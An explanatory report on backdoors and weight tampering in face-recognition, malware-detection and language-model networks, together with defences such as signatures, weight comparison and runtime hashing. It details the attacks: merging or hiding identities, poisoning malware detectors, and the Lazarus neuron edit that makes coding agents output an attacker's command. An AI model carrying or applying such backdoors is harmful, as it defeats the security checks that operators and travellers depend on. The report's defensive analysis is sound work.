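| First network, look-alikes | 94.85% | 94.66% | 77.48% | 94.69% | 99.48% |
| Second network, look-alikes | 92.75% | 92.74% | 67.52% | 92.68% | 99.53% |

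Merging works less well in the look-alike test because the threshold there is stricter, so more of the merged pairs are too far apart to match. Scattering works better with a stricter threshold, so an operator who tightens it to keep impostors out makes a scattered person slightly more likely to go unrecognised.

The researchers also merged pairs of celebrities who look nothing alike. After they merged Morgan Freeman and Scarlett Johansson, the network matched a photo of one to a photo of the other 98.47% of the time. Its ordinary accuracy fell from 99.35% to 99.33%. Three other celebrity pairs gave similar results. An earlier attack that changed weights to let one person impersonate another had succeeded only about 37% of the time.

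The researchers also hid ten celebrities, one at a time. The network then failed to match 97.02% to 98.31% of the pairs of photos of the hidden person, and accuracy fell by at most 0.10 percentage points. Hiding all ten in the same network lowered accuracy to 98.87%, and the network still failed to match at least 96.39% of the pairs for each celebrity. Several attackers could therefore alter the same network without knowing about each other.

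An attacker can target only a limited number of people without being noticed. In *WIP*, Khan and colleagues at the University of Kansas and Sandia merged 40 pairs of people in one network, and its accuracy fell from 99.8% to 89.8%. Scattering 40 people lowered accuracy by about three percentage points. An attacker who wants to get one impostor through a gate needs to target far fewer people.

These experiments used celebrity photos and a single network design. Nobody has shown that the attack works on the commercial algorithm at the US border, and an attacker would first have to obtain its weights. Border photos have more uniform lighting and poses, which would probably make each person's cone narrower and merging more reliable, but that is a guess.

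Unlike OneFlip, Weight Surgery needs no trigger. A merged impostor shows up with an ordinary face, and a guard would find nothing to remove.

The change also resembles fine-tuning. Developers often adapt a public face recognition network by retraining only its last layer, which is the only layer that Weight Surgery alters. An attacker could publish an altered copy as an improved version, and a buyer would expect its last layer and its hash to differ from the original's. The simplest form of the attack leaves a trace, because the last layer's table of weights has one dimension fewer than ordinary training usually produces. But Zehavi and colleagues also describe a variant without this trace, so its absence doesn't show that the network is clean.

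### What merging and scattering do at a gate

The effect of each change depends on what the system uses the match for:

| Use | A and B merged | A scattered |
|---|---|---|
| Passport check | A passes with B's passport | The gate refuses A, who has to see an officer |
| Arrival or boarding by search | A's face can retrieve B's record | The search finds nobody, and staff check A's documents |
| Office gate | A, an outsider, enters as the employee B | A, an employee, is locked out |
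| Watchlist camera | A sets off the alarm meant for B | A walks past without an alarm |

Merging is the direct way to gain unauthorized entry. An impostor merged with B could travel on B's ticket and passport, since B's photo is in the gallery and the impostor's face matches it. B could be an accomplice who lent the passport or a victim who lost it. The Department of Homeland Security argues that its galleries protect against impostors because someone who is not on the passenger list will not match anyone in the gallery, but this would not stop a merged impostor.

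At an office, B doesn't have to know about the attack. The attacker only needs photos of B, which may be on the company's website. The entry log will record that B came in, so after a theft the investigators would probably question B first.

Scattering is more useful against a watchlist. Officers may stop a departing traveller if the system produces a "hit", according to EB5 Insights' *CBP Expands Biometric Exit Controls* (2026). A scattered person's photo is unlikely to produce one. NIST gives the related example of someone who was refused a visa and applies again under another name. If the search misses the earlier photo, the applicant may get the visa.

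But the same change makes a passport gate refuse the scattered person, which attracts attention. Officers on duty at US departure gates get an immediate alert on their mobile devices when a traveller doesn't match. A fugitive whose photo isn't on a list might draw less attention if the network were intact.

Scattering also fails some of the time. The ten hidden celebrities still matched in about 2.2% of comparisons on average. If a gallery holds six photos of a person and the comparisons are independent, at least one of them will match a new picture about one time in eight. A street camera takes many pictures of each passer-by, and each picture is another chance for a match. The pictures resemble each other, so the comparisons are not independent and the true figure is probably lower, but a wanted person could not rely on staying hidden for long.

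An attacker could also alter the weights so that the system fails to recognise another person. A traveller targeted this way would have to see an officer on every trip, because rescanning their face would rarely help. This would be a nuisance for most people, but it could be dangerous for an engineer who has to reach a control room in an emergency.

### Why tests miss the merged pair

Suppose a company has enrolled 50,000 people in its access system, and an attacker has merged two of them. The number of possible pairs is

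50,000 × 49,999 / 2 = 1,249,975,000

or about 1.25 billion. A test of one million randomly chosen pairs has a chance of 1,000,000 in 1,249,975,000, or 0.08%, of including the merged pair. To have an even chance, the company would need to test about 625 million pairs. Even if the test included the pair, it would record one error in a million comparisons, which could easily pass for an ordinary false match.

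The company can, however, compare every pair instead of choosing pairs at random. It needs to compute each person's embedding only once, and a modern computer can then compare all 1.25 billion pairs within minutes. If an intact network wrongly matches one pair in a million, the list of matches will contain about 1,250 false ones as well as the merged pair. Ordinary false matches tend to lie just inside the threshold, whereas merged people are often as close together as two photos of the same person. The company could therefore check the photos of the closest pairs first, although these would also include twins and employees who have enrolled twice.

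This only works if both people are in the database. An outsider merged with an employee appears in none of the 1.25 billion pairs, because the company has no photo of the outsider. A bigger test has the same problem. NIST searches for 858,098 photos in a gallery of 727,975, which makes about 625 billion comparisons, but none involve the impostor unless the impostor's photo is in the collection.

Scattering is much easier to find. The company can compare two photos of each employee, which takes only 50,000 comparisons. If the network normally recognises 98% of people, about 1,000 employees will fail, and the company can test them again with more photos. Almost all of those who aren't scattered should eventually pass, while a scattered person will keep failing. The police can check a watchlist in the same way if they have at least two photos of each person on it.

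### Comparing an earlier layer with the last

Khan and colleagues propose a defence that doesn't need an approved copy of the network. Weight Surgery changes only the last layer, so the outputs of earlier layers still distinguish the merged people. The defence compares a decision based on an earlier layer with one based on the last layer, and raises an alarm if they disagree.

It first needs to know what normal distances look like. The researchers took 64 pairs of photos of the same person and 64 pairs of different people, and measured the distances at both layers. They fitted a bell curve to each of the four sets of distances. For a new pair of photos, each layer's verdict is

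r = p(different) / (p(same) + p(different))

where p(same) and p(different) are the heights of that layer's two curves at the measured distance. The result is close to 1 if the layer indicates two different people and close to 0 if it indicates one person. The disagreement is

Δ = |r(last) − r(earlier)|

Suppose an impostor's photo and the passport photo give 0.97 at the earlier layer and 0.04 at the last. Then Δ is 0.93, and a system that raises an alarm at 0.8 would stop the impostor. The check adds negligible computation because the network already computes the earlier layer's output.

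Khan and colleagues tested this on 1,000 copies of FaceNet with one merged pair each and 1,000 copies with four scattered people each. Recall is the share of affected photo pairs that the defence catches, and the false-positive rate is the share of unaffected pairs that it flags:

| False-positive rate | Recall for merging |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 95.6% |
| 0.01% | 92.5% |
| 0.0016% | 88.9% |

For scattering, recall was 92.0% at a false-positive rate of 0.1% and fell to 82.1% at the strictest setting. Scattering is harder to detect because the distance between a person's photos grows by very different amounts, and sometimes the two layers don't differ enough.

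At an airport that checks 100,000 travellers a day, a false-positive rate of 0.1% means 100 false alarms a day. Nearly every alarm would be false, since merged impostors must be extremely rare. But if the system recognises 98% of travellers, staff already check about 2,000 people a day by hand, so another 100 seems manageable. An alarm also identifies the affected person, whereas a hash can only show that the file has changed.

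The paper is a working draft, and the defence has been shown on only one network design. The defence also depends on the attacker leaving the earlier layers alone. An attacker who knows about it could alter those layers too, although this would be a different and probably harder attack than Weight Surgery.

A more practical weakness is that the defence may miss pairs of people who look alike. Khan and colleagues point out that merging Freeman and Johansson is easy to detect because the earlier layer distinguishes them with high confidence. For two similar faces, that layer may have low confidence or give the wrong answer. An impostor who expects an officer to glance at the passport has good reason to choose a similar-looking partner. The recall figures come from randomly chosen pairs, so they probably overstate how well the defence would work against a careful impostor.

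### What a badge or a guard changes

If a gate uses only face recognition, an outsider merged with an employee can get in by walking up to the camera. If the gate also requires a badge, the outsider needs that employee's badge too, because the system verifies the face against the photo linked to the badge instead of searching all the enrolled photos. The face check would normally stop someone using a stolen badge, but it won't stop this outsider, so keeping them out depends on the badge alone, or on the badge and its PIN if the company requires both.

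Fingerprints give stronger protection because a change to the face recognition network doesn't affect them. According to the Department of Homeland Security, every inspection booth at entry has a fingerprint reader. CBP takes fingerprints from most foreign travellers when it first encounters them, but it may skip them on later trips where it uses face comparison. It can still ask for them if the face doesn't match.

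This fallback helps travellers whom the machine wrongly refuses, including any whom an attacker has scattered. It does not catch a merged impostor, because the machine reports a match and nobody has a reason to ask for fingerprints. Taking fingerprints from a random sample of matched travellers would catch some of these impostors, but it would use up some of the time that face recognition saves.

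A guard can catch a merged impostor who looks nothing like the passport photo. US officers train to recognise impostors, and they can question travellers on arrival. The department says that face comparison alone never decides whether someone may enter, and cites research in which people and algorithms together compared faces better than either alone. That benefit depends on whether the officer is willing to overrule the machine. Dratsch and colleagues found that even experienced radiologists often followed wrong suggestions presented as coming from AI software. An officer who sees "match" on the screen might do the same, especially if the two faces are similar.

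Departure gates have less protection. CBP officers are not permanently stationed there, airline staff handle boarding, and some airlines accept a face match instead of a boarding pass. If the camera reports a match, it is possible that nobody compares the passenger with a photo.

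## Malware detection: missed malware and blocked legitimate software

The neural network is one of several checks that an antivirus product runs on the same file, so the harm from altered weights depends partly on what the other checks catch. At a departure gate, by contrast, a face match may be the only check.

### A network among other checks

The oldest method is signature matching. Analysts who have identified a malicious file record its hash or some typical strings of bytes, and the product looks for them in every new file. This works well for known malware, but an attacker can often defeat it by changing the file slightly. According to Microsoft, most modern malware constantly mutates for this reason, so Microsoft's Defender products also use machine learning, behaviour analysis and heuristics (rules about suspicious features).

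According to Microsoft, when Defender encounters an unknown file, small models on the computer reach a verdict within milliseconds. Heuristic rules compare the file with known malware, and an emulator runs it in a simulated environment to see what it unpacks. If the file is still unknown, Defender sends a description of it, or the file itself, to Microsoft's servers, where larger models examine it. Some are deep neural networks that analyse the full contents of a suspicious file while the customer's computer holds it back for a few seconds. Others analyse what the file does in an isolated environment called a sandbox. Defender also looks up the reputation of related files and web addresses. Once a program is running, Defender monitors its behaviour and memory.

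Malware detectors differ in how they represent a file. The American security company CrowdStrike (2022) reduces each file to a list of thousands of numbers that describe its properties. In *Jigsaw Puzzle*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2022) attacked a research detector for Android apps that uses 10,000 yes-or-no features, such as whether the app requests a certain permission. For a typical app, about 50 of them are "yes".

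MalConv, a research network that appears in many experiments, takes in the bytes of a Windows program directly. Pairs of filters slide along the file, each covering 500 bytes at a time, and the network keeps only the strongest response of each pair:

zₖ = the maximum over all positions t of aₖ(t) × σ(bₖ(t))

Here aₖ(t) and bₖ(t) are the outputs of the two filters in pair k at position t, and σ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. Another layer combines these maxima into a score between 0 for "clean" and 1 for "malicious". Because only the strongest response counts, a few bytes can affect the verdict on a program a million bytes long. This helps the network find a small malicious part in a large program, but a backdoor's trigger can also be very short.

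### Which products use neural networks

Microsoft's documents are the most specific. They describe deep neural networks running on its servers, but don't specify whether the small models on customers' computers are neural networks too. Sophos (2018), a British security company, announced a deep neural network for its Intercept X product and still advertises its current endpoint product as using deep learning. A guide from Sophos (2025) also describes a neural network that detects malicious web addresses and runs in the company's endpoint, firewall, email and mobile products. CrowdStrike uses machine learning both on customers' computers and on its own servers, but its 2022 account doesn't specify the kind of model.

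Independent tests score the whole product, so even a perfect score doesn't show how much a neural network contributed. It wouldn't rule out a backdoor either. CrowdStrike, for example, reports that it detected every attack, with no false positives, in a 2025 evaluation by MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation.

Vendors seem to update the neural network weights less often than the rest of their products. Microsoft's *Use safe deployment practices to safeguard and manage your environment* says that Defender receives new detection data up to several times a day and new software every month, but gives no schedule for retraining the neural networks. CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) says that the models on customers' computers change only when the company releases a new version of its program. Its behavioural rules change several times a day, according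 to CrowdStrike's *Technical Details*.

Sophos said in 2018 that its model "requires infrequent updates", so an altered model on customers' computers could remain in use for weeks or months if nobody noticed. A vendor can replace a model on its own servers at any time. Sophos' *Version 2025.2.2.4 Windows Server 2016* listed a new version of the machine learning engine, though an engine can change without its weights changing.

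### One million files a day

Suppose a vendor's network classifies one million new files a day, of which 1,000 are malicious. It catches 95% of the malware and wrongly flags 0.01% of the clean files. The table compares this intact network with three altered versions.

| | Intact | One family hidden | Detection falls to 60% | False positives rise to 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious files caught | 950 | 945 | 600 | 950 |
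| Malicious files missed | 50 | 55 | 400 | 50 |
| Clean files blocked | 100 | 100 | 100 | 9,990 |
| Share of malware caught | 95% | 94.5% | 60% | 95% |
| Share of alarms that are correct | 90% | 90% | 86% | 9% |

Vendors keep false positive rates very low because clean files outnumber malicious ones by 999 to 1. At a false positive rate of 1%, more than nine in ten alarms would be wrong. CrowdStrike points out that a single wrong detection takes up analysts' time and can automatically trigger countermeasures that shut down services. The company therefore tests each new model on stored descriptions of widely used files before release.

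That check should stop a model that blocks nearly 10,000 clean files a day. If the model reached customers anyway, they would probably complain within hours. Tampering would be harder to catch if the altered weights made the network block only one company's in-house software, which a scan of widely used files wouldn't include. The company would notice at once but might well mistake the problem for an ordinary false positive.

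A general fall in detection is also fairly easy to find, because a vendor can run the network on malware it already knows.

The hidden family is the difficult case. In the example it consists of five new files a day, all of which the intact network would have caught. Even if the network doesn't change, the number it catches varies by chance from day to day, with a standard deviation of

√(1,000 × 0.95 × 0.05) ≈ 6.9

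so a drop of five on one day means nothing. Over 30 days the drop adds up to 150 files, against a standard deviation of about 38, and a vendor with complete records could see it. But this assumes that the vendor eventually learns which files were malicious and that the mix of malware stays the same, which it doesn't. If the author starts the family only after altering the weights, there isn't even a drop, because the network never caught any of these files.

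### Why nobody hears about a miss

When the network misses malware, it labels the file clean, as it does the 998,900 clean files it passes that day. The vendor finds out only if another check, another company or a victim discovers the malware.

Analysts routinely discover malware that a detector has missed. CrowdStrike's *EMBER2024* (2025) describes a research dataset of more than 3.2 million files that includes malware known to have got past antivirus products. Because every detector misses some malware, a new miss doesn't make anyone suspect that the weights were tampered with. Analysts would add a signature for the file and include the file in the next round of training.

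Comparing antivirus products can help reveal a backdoor in one of them. VirusTotal, a website that scans submitted files with many antivirus engines, shows which engines flag a file as malicious. A backdoor in one vendor's network doesn't affect the others, so a vendor that compared results might notice a malware family that only its own product misses. This comparison requires copies of the malware, and its author can keep them from reaching vendors for some time by targeting only a few chosen victims.

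### One model on every computer

A model altered before release would reach all of a vendor's customers, and an accident in July 2024 showed how quickly a faulty file can spread. CrowdStrike released a faulty update at 04:09 UTC on 19 July and withdrew it 78 minutes later, at 05:27, but it still crashed about 8.5 million Windows systems, according to Cybersecurity Dive. The update contained behavioural rules and no neural network, and no attacker was involved. An automated check had approved it because the check had a bug. The crashes were obvious immediately, but an altered model that missed one malware family would be harder to notice because the computers would keep running normally.

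CrowdStrike already released its models in stages at that time, starting with its own computers. Microsoft does the same with its software updates and checks for false positives, poor performance and faults at each stage. These checks should expose a model that blocks clean programs, but probably not one with a backdoor. Few of the first computers to receive it would encounter the malware it lets through, and those that did would report nothing.

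CrowdStrike's customers can also choose to stay one or two versions behind. If an update contained a tampered model, some of them would keep the intact one for a while, and the same file could set off an alarm on one computer but not on another. An administrator who investigated that difference would have a clue to the tampering, though newer versions of a detector can also give different results from older ones without any tampering.

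### Altering a malware network directly

In *TriggerOne*, a master's thesis from Milan (academic year 2020–21), Di Cesare altered the weights of a public, already trained copy of MalConv, a malware-detection network, without access to its original training. Di Cesare planted a backdoor in three ways: retraining the network, editing selected weights, and overwriting part of it with a much smaller network that responds only to the trigger. In each case the trigger was a short string of bytes that doesn't affect what the program does.

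| Version of MalConv | Malware with the trigger that passes | Ordinary malware caught | Clean files passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | – | 67.6% | 99.9% |
| Retrained | 97.4% | 94.1% | 92.7% |
| Selected weights edited | 91.5% | 73.2% | 99.3% |
| Part of the network overwritten | 97.5% | 67.4% | 99.6% |

The success rates for the last two versions are slightly inflated. These networks miss 27 to 33% of ordinary malware, so many of the files would have passed without the trigger.

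An attacker could publish the retrained version as an improved model, because it catches far more ordinary malware than the original. It caught 85% of a Korean collection, for example, compared with 34% for the original. Di Cesare tried an accuracy check as a defence and concluded that it would not have stopped any of the three versions, but the check compared only how much malware each version caught. A check that included clean files would have caught the retrained version, which wrongly flagged 7.3% of them, compared with 0.1% for the original. In the example above, a 7.3% rate would block about 73,000 files a day, and no antivirus company would release such a model.

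Two other defences worked against some versions. Inspecting the weights can reveal editing, which left obvious traces, with some values as extreme as −27 when none in the original went much beyond 2. Switching off the least active neurons reduced the share of triggered malware that passed to about 27% in both directly altered versions, roughly the share that passes without a backdoor. In the retrained version, 96% still passed.

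Large vendors are unlikely to download a network like this. Yang and colleagues note that antivirus companies usually train their own detectors and seldom start from a public model. Di Cesare's attack is therefore more of a threat to small firms and research groups, or to a vendor with an insider who can write to the model file.

### Letting the vendor train the backdoor

Antivirus vendors have to collect files from outside, often through websites where anyone can submit one. An attacker can submit harmless programs that contain a trigger. The vendor correctly labels them as clean, and during the next round of training the network may learn to treat the trigger as a sign of a clean file. If it does, the backdoor is in the weights before anyone approves them, so a later comparison with the approved copy can't reveal it.

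Earlier backdoors of this kind let through any malware with the trigger. Yang and colleagues reasoned that malware authors care only about their own work, and that a narrower backdoor would be harder to find. Their attack, Jigsaw Puzzle, aims for

M′(own malware + trigger) = clean

M′(other malware + trigger) = malicious

while files without the trigger get the same answers as before. The backdoor responds to the trigger in combination with features that one author's programs have in common.

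The researchers tested the backdoor on 149,534 Android apps, including malware from 400 families. About 100 poisoned apps made up 0.1% of the training data. For the ten families they chose to protect, 74 to 98% of the malware with the trigger evaded detection. The trigger also let through 9 to 66% of other authors' malware, so the backdoor was less selective for some families than for others. On ordinary apps, the network's F1 score, which combines the share of malware caught with the share of alarms that were correct, stayed at about 0.926.

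The narrower backdoor was harder to find. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, MNTD, the detection tool that also mostly failed against BadBone, scored between 0.51 and 0.56 on Jigsaw Puzzle, compared with 0.96 on a conventional backdoor in the same kind of network. Even when the vendor already had two thirds of the family's samples with the correct label, at least 88% of the protected malware got past the malware detector. Many of these tests changed only the numerical descriptions of apps. When Yang and colleagues put the trigger into the apps' code for three families, 79 to 93% of the protected malware got past the detector.

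In *PBP* (2024), Nguyen, Tran and colleagues later repaired networks with such backdoors, including Jigsaw Puzzle, but a vendor first needs a reason to attempt a repair.

In the most recent result for neural networks, *RAMP*, Xin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) poisoned 1% of the data used to fine-tune MalConv, or 320 of 32,000 files. With an ordinary trigger, only about 5% of malware got past the detector. Two versions of their attack, which used specially prepared clean files, raised this to 73% and 65% on average, although individual runs varied widely. Accuracy on files without the trigger fell by only about 0.1 percentage points.

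A more robust version of MalConv let through only about 14% of the malware under the same conditions, but more than 99% when Xin and colleagues combined their method with a better trigger from earlier research. The attacker needs the detector's scores for many files before the update, so a vendor can make the attack harder by limiting how often outsiders may query the detector.

Xin and colleagues used VirusTotal only to check that the poisoned clean files still looked clean. They submitted 200 files, and at least five engines flagged about 1% of them, so a vendor that relies on such verdicts would label nearly all the files as clean. The researchers didn't test whether any malware could get past a commercial product.

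*Trigger Value Selection in Clean-Label Malware Backdoors* (Utomo, Okamoto and colleagues, 2026) suggests that screening the training data can help. The researchers poisoned 1% of the training data for detectors made of decision trees, which have no neural network weights. On one collection, the two most effective triggers worked on 98 to 99% of malware, but a screening program found practically all the poisoned files. Another trigger worked on 94%, and the program found only 6% of its poisoned files. The experiments used numerical descriptions of files, so it is unclear how well these triggers would work in real programs.

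| Study | How the detector changed | Detector | Commercial product tested? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Di Cesare | Direct changes to the weights; retraining | MalConv | No |
| Yang and colleagues | Poisoned training data | Android research network | No |
| Xin and colleagues | Poisoned fine-tuning data | Two versions of MalConv | No |
| Utomo and colleagues | Poisoned training data | Decision trees | No |

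Commercial vendors have far more training data than these research models used. CrowdStrike said in 2022 that its labelled collection grew by tens of millions of examples every training cycle. Poisoning 1% of ten million files would require 100,000 poisoned files, and Jigsaw Puzzle's 0.1% would require 10,000. A fixed number might be enough regardless of the amount of clean data, but these studies don't establish that. Vendors also select their training files, so many of the poisoned ones might never be used.

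### How far the other layers compensate

If the network misses a file, another layer may still catch it. Suppose the other layers catch 80% of what the network misses. The number of malicious files that get past the whole product is then

files missed by the product = files missed by the network × (1 − 0.8)

In the earlier example, the other layers reduce the intact network's 50 misses a day to 10. Hiding the family raises the number to 11, and lowering detection to 60% raises it to 80. The other layers still prevent most of the harm, but a general fall in detection leaves customers with eight times as many misses as before.

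The 80% is an average, and the author of the hidden family can do better, because anyone can buy an antivirus product and test malware against it before releasing the malware. An author willing to alter a network would presumably also make sure that the signatures and heuristics don't recognise the files.

Behaviour monitoring is harder to evade, because the trigger in these experiments changes how the network judges a file but not what the program does. Microsoft says Defender monitors more than 500 attack techniques and can stop an attack that has already started, though the attack may already have done some harm by then. Encrypting a whole disk takes time, so stopping the program halfway saves many files, but stealing passwords may take only seconds.

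The layers also depend on one another. Microsoft's servers examine files that checks on the customer's computer flag as unknown or suspicious. If an altered model on the computer makes a file look harmless, the computer may never send it to the servers unless another check flags it. A neural network can also catch malware that the other layers miss. Microsoft's *Detonating a bad rabbit* (2017) describes a new version of the Spora ransomware, which a deep neural network on Microsoft's servers blocked within seconds. If someone had altered that network to let Spora through, customers would have had to rely on slower checks.

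Other layers correct false positives more reliably. CrowdStrike's servers can overrule a wrong detection on customers' computers, and Sophos keeps a central list of files that its products should not block. Sophos says this list lets it set its neural network to detect malware very aggressively. Its 2025 release notes mention a fix that prevents machine learning detections when the product can't look up a file's reputation in time. An altered network that flagged a popular program would therefore probably not block it for long. A program that only one company uses has less protection, since Sophos may know nothing about it.

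These corrections require a connection to the vendor. A factory or laboratory computer that is deliberately kept off the internet relies on the local checks, so altered weights would do more damage there. Such a computer also tends to receive new versions late. The delay could protect it from an altered model at first, but could also leave it with that model long after other customers have a clean one.

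Someone who has broken into the vendor's systems may also be able to bypass several layers of detection at once, for instance by adding a malicious file to the central list of permitted files. That would be easier than altering the network, but a backdoor in the weights can also let through malware that hasn't been written yet.

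## Checking that the deployed weights are the approved ones

An operator who has kept the approved weights can look for tampering without knowing what the tampering does. The stored file is the easiest thing to check, so a careful operator starts there and then adds checks on the running system.

### Hashes and signatures

The operator computes a hash of the approved weight file, stores it securely, and checks before each use that the deployed file has the same hash. SHA-256, a common method, produces a 256-bit hash from a file of any size. The chance that an altered file has the same hash by accident is about 1 in 10⁷⁷, and nobody knows a practical way to construct such a file.

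The weak point is the stored hash. If a developer publishes a model and its hash on the same web page, an attacker who can replace one can probably replace the other. A digital signature prevents this. The developer signs the hash with a private key, and anyone can check the result with the matching public key:

signature = Sign(private key, hash of the file)

Verify(public key, hash of the file, signature) = valid or invalid

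An attacker who changes the file can compute its new hash but can't sign it without the private key. The operator still has to check whose key made the signature, because an impostor can publish an altered model with a valid signature of their own.

A model usually consists of several files. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a standard from the Open Source Security Foundation in which the developer lists every file with its hash and signs the list. The list can include the weights, the settings and even the training data. A trained medical prompt or a threshold in a settings file gets the same protection as the weights if the developer lists it. The signature is in a separate file, so the standard also works for formats such as ONNX that have no built-in signature.

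*Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025) announced the first full version of the model-signing software in April 2025. NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* says the company has signed every model it publishes in its own catalogue since March 2025 and was the first major model hub to offer signatures. ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), a European standard, requires developers to release hashes of the model components they pass on to others. National standards bodies had until the end of September 2026 to adopt it, so a hospital or an airport can now cite it in a contract.

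Many operators are not ready to use these checks. According to Help Net Security's *Cisco releases open-source toolkit for verifying AI model lineage* (2026), companies rarely record how they alter the models they download, and many repositories offer little cryptographic proof of where a model came from. A signature also gives no protection if the program that loads the weights doesn't check it.

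### What a valid signature leaves open

A developer can sign a model that somebody has already tampered with, and every later check against the signature will succeed. This applies to a dishonest supplier's backbone, a malware detector trained on poisoned files, and weights that an insider edits the day before release. According to Zeng and colleagues, a signature shows who signed a model and whether it has changed since, but not whether it is safe. ETSI's standard also requires anyone who intends to use a released model to rerun its evaluations, but these will miss a backdoor whose trigger they don't contain.

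Fine-tuning changes the weights, so the check fails even when nobody has tampered with them. If staff see a failed check after every routine update, they will soon ignore failures. The operator therefore has to test, approve and sign each new version, and ETSI's standard recommends treating a major update as a new model for this purpose.

Separate hashes for each layer help when fine-tuning is supposed to change only part of the network. *Sentry* (Gan and Ghodsi, 2025) presents software that computes them. If a contractor was hired to retrain only the last layer, the hashes of all the other layers should still match, and a mismatch would show that the contractor changed more than agreed. This check wouldn't catch Weight Surgery, which changes only the last layer.

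A signature on the weight file does not protect the weights once the computer has copied them into memory. Paul and Zuzak compared the safeguards that Amazon, Microsoft and Google offer customers who run models on their cloud services. These safeguards, which include signatures, access controls and checks on the software package, mostly apply before the model starts running.

### Comparing with the reference copy

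A hash shows only that something has changed. Subtracting each approved weight from the corresponding deployed one shows where, and by how much:

Δᵢ = wᵢ(deployed) − wᵢ(approved)

If nobody has authorised an update, the deployed weights should match the approved ones exactly, and a single difference is enough to raise the alarm. After fine-tuning, many differences are legitimate, and the operator has to judge whether an attacker also changed any weights.

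Zeng and colleagues at Microsoft showed in November 2026 how small that change can be. Their backdoor, Lazarus, targets language models that run commands on a user's computer. The last block of such a model contains thousands of neurons, and some of them hardly ever affect its output. Each neuron adds

silu(g · h) × (u · h) × d

to the model's running result. Here h is a list of numbers that represents the text so far, g, u and d are the neuron's weights, and silu(z) = z / (1 + e⁻ᶻ). This function works like a gate. For z = −8 it gives about −0.003, and for z = 8 it gives about 8. In an edited neuron the gate stays closed on ordinary text and opens when the trigger appears, and d then pushes the model towards one particular piece of the attacker's command. A command made of seven pieces needs about seven neurons.

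Zeng and colleagues edited seven of more than 12,000 neurons in the last block of a model with eight billion weights. The model then predicted the attacker's command in at least 98.8% of test cases with the trigger and in none without it. They edited six neurons in a larger model, and the trigger worked in 83.7% of cases. The larger model solved 41 of 88 command-line tasks before the edit and 37 after it, but it had only one attempt at each task, so chance could explain the difference. The trigger's success rates come from recorded sessions, and agents working freely might behave somewhat differently.

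The experiments are relevant here because the attack needed so few neurons and didn't take an expert to invent. Claude Code, an AI coding agent, discovered the basic method by itself in February 2026. The experiments didn't include networks that analyze medical scans, recognize faces or detect malware.

Dimitris Papailiopoulos, one of the researchers, told Help Net Security that reliable detection requires a comparison with the original weights. Microsoft recommends making this comparison before deployment and after every update. For fine-tuned models, it advises checking how the changes are distributed, since legitimate fine-tuning tends to change weights broadly, whereas an implant makes large changes to a few groups of weights.

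The rule fits Lazarus and OneFlip, which makes a single weight much larger, but it would fail against some other backdoors. The tiny changes that Garg and colleagues spread over many weights would look much like ordinary fine-tuning, as would those made by Weight Surgery. Comparing the weights finds all of these changes, but the pattern of differences can't prove that a change is harmless.

The operator can get better evidence by repeating the fine-tuning from the approved copy with the same data and settings. The resulting weights should be nearly identical to the deployed ones. They may differ slightly even without tampering, because graphics processors don't always add numbers in the same order and the rounding differences can grow during training. Repeating a conversion to 8-bit weights is easier, because it involves no training and usually gives exactly the same numbers.

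Some operators no longer know which original their model came from. Cisco has published a free tool that tests whether two language models or similar networks have a common ancestor. According to Help Net Security, it first compares their designs. If the result is inconclusive, it compares five properties of the weights that survive fine-tuning, such as the geometric relationships between the lists of numbers that represent words. A positive result identifies the original, which the operator can then obtain from its developer and use for the comparison. It isn't evidence of safety, because a backdoored copy has the same ancestor as a clean one.

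### Searching without the original

If no trustworthy original exists, the operator can search the weights for anything unusual. Zeng and colleagues tested this on 114 models with a Lazarus backdoor and 103 public models without one. They gave each model to two AI systems, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, which had up to two hours to inspect it and could label it tampered with, clean or undetermined. They also trained a simple detector on five properties of the neurons, including how large a neuron's weights are compared with those of its neighbours, and tested it on 66 of the models.

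| Method | Backdoored models flagged | Clean models flagged |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 72.8% | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 56.1% | 1.9% |
| Detector with five properties | 91.4% | 9.7% |

GPT-6 Astra abstained on nearly all of the clean models and never classified any model as clean. Claude Opus 5.5 gave verdicts, but it classified 41% of the backdoored models as clean.

The detector caught 32 of 35 backdoored models (91.4%) and wrongly flagged three of 31 clean ones (9.7%). Even this false alarm rate would be hard for a repository to manage. Suppose that one model in 1,000 has a backdoor of this kind. Among 10,000 models, the detector would flag about nine of the ten backdoored ones and 967 of the others, so about 99% of its alarms would be false. It is better suited to a hospital that wants a second opinion on one model than to a site that hosts millions.

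All 114 backdoored models were made from the same three originals with the same type of edit, and the detector was trained on examples of that type. ITPro's *Microsoft says small tweaks to model weights could create AI ‘sleeper agents’* quotes Kevin Kirkwood, head of security at the software firm Exabeam, who objects that catching experimental edits doesn't prove that a scanner would catch an attacker who designs around it. He is right, because an attacker who knows the five properties can try to keep each of them within the normal range. Those adjustments would not hide the edit from someone who has the original weights to compare against.

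Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) presented another scanner for language models in February. According to The Hacker News (2026), the scanner relies on three signs of how a trigger affects a model's internal behaviour.

### Checks while the network runs

Error-correcting memory is the simplest protection against bit flips. It stores a few extra check bits with each block of data and uses them to test the block whenever the computer reads it. Typical designs repair one flipped bit per block and detect two, but three or more can go undetected. Switching it on stopped GPUBreach, and a sudden rise in corrected errors can warn operators that somebody may be trying Rowhammer. It doesn't protect against a program that writes new weights into memory in the normal way, because the memory computes correct check bits for them.

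The operator can catch changes to the weights by hashing them again after they have reached memory. Gan and Ghodsi's software does this on the graphics processor as the weights load. It divides them into blocks, hashes the blocks in parallel and then combines the hashes in pairs until one is left, forming a structure called a Merkle tree. On an ordinary processor, hashing a language model with 1.6 billion weights can take 26 seconds. The new software was up to 269 times as fast as the conventional method. Speed hardly matters for a smaller network, since an image network with 25 million weights would take about 0.4 seconds even at the slower rate.

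Gan and Ghodsi assume that any tampering happens before loading, but an operator could repeat the hash on a schedule. If the check runs every hour and an attacker changes the weights at a random moment and leaves them changed, the network will use the altered weights for half an hour on average before a check detects them. At an airport that screens 100,000 travellers a day, spread evenly, about 2,000 would pass through in that time. If the attacker restores the original weights after five minutes, the hourly check has a 1 in 12 chance of detecting the change.

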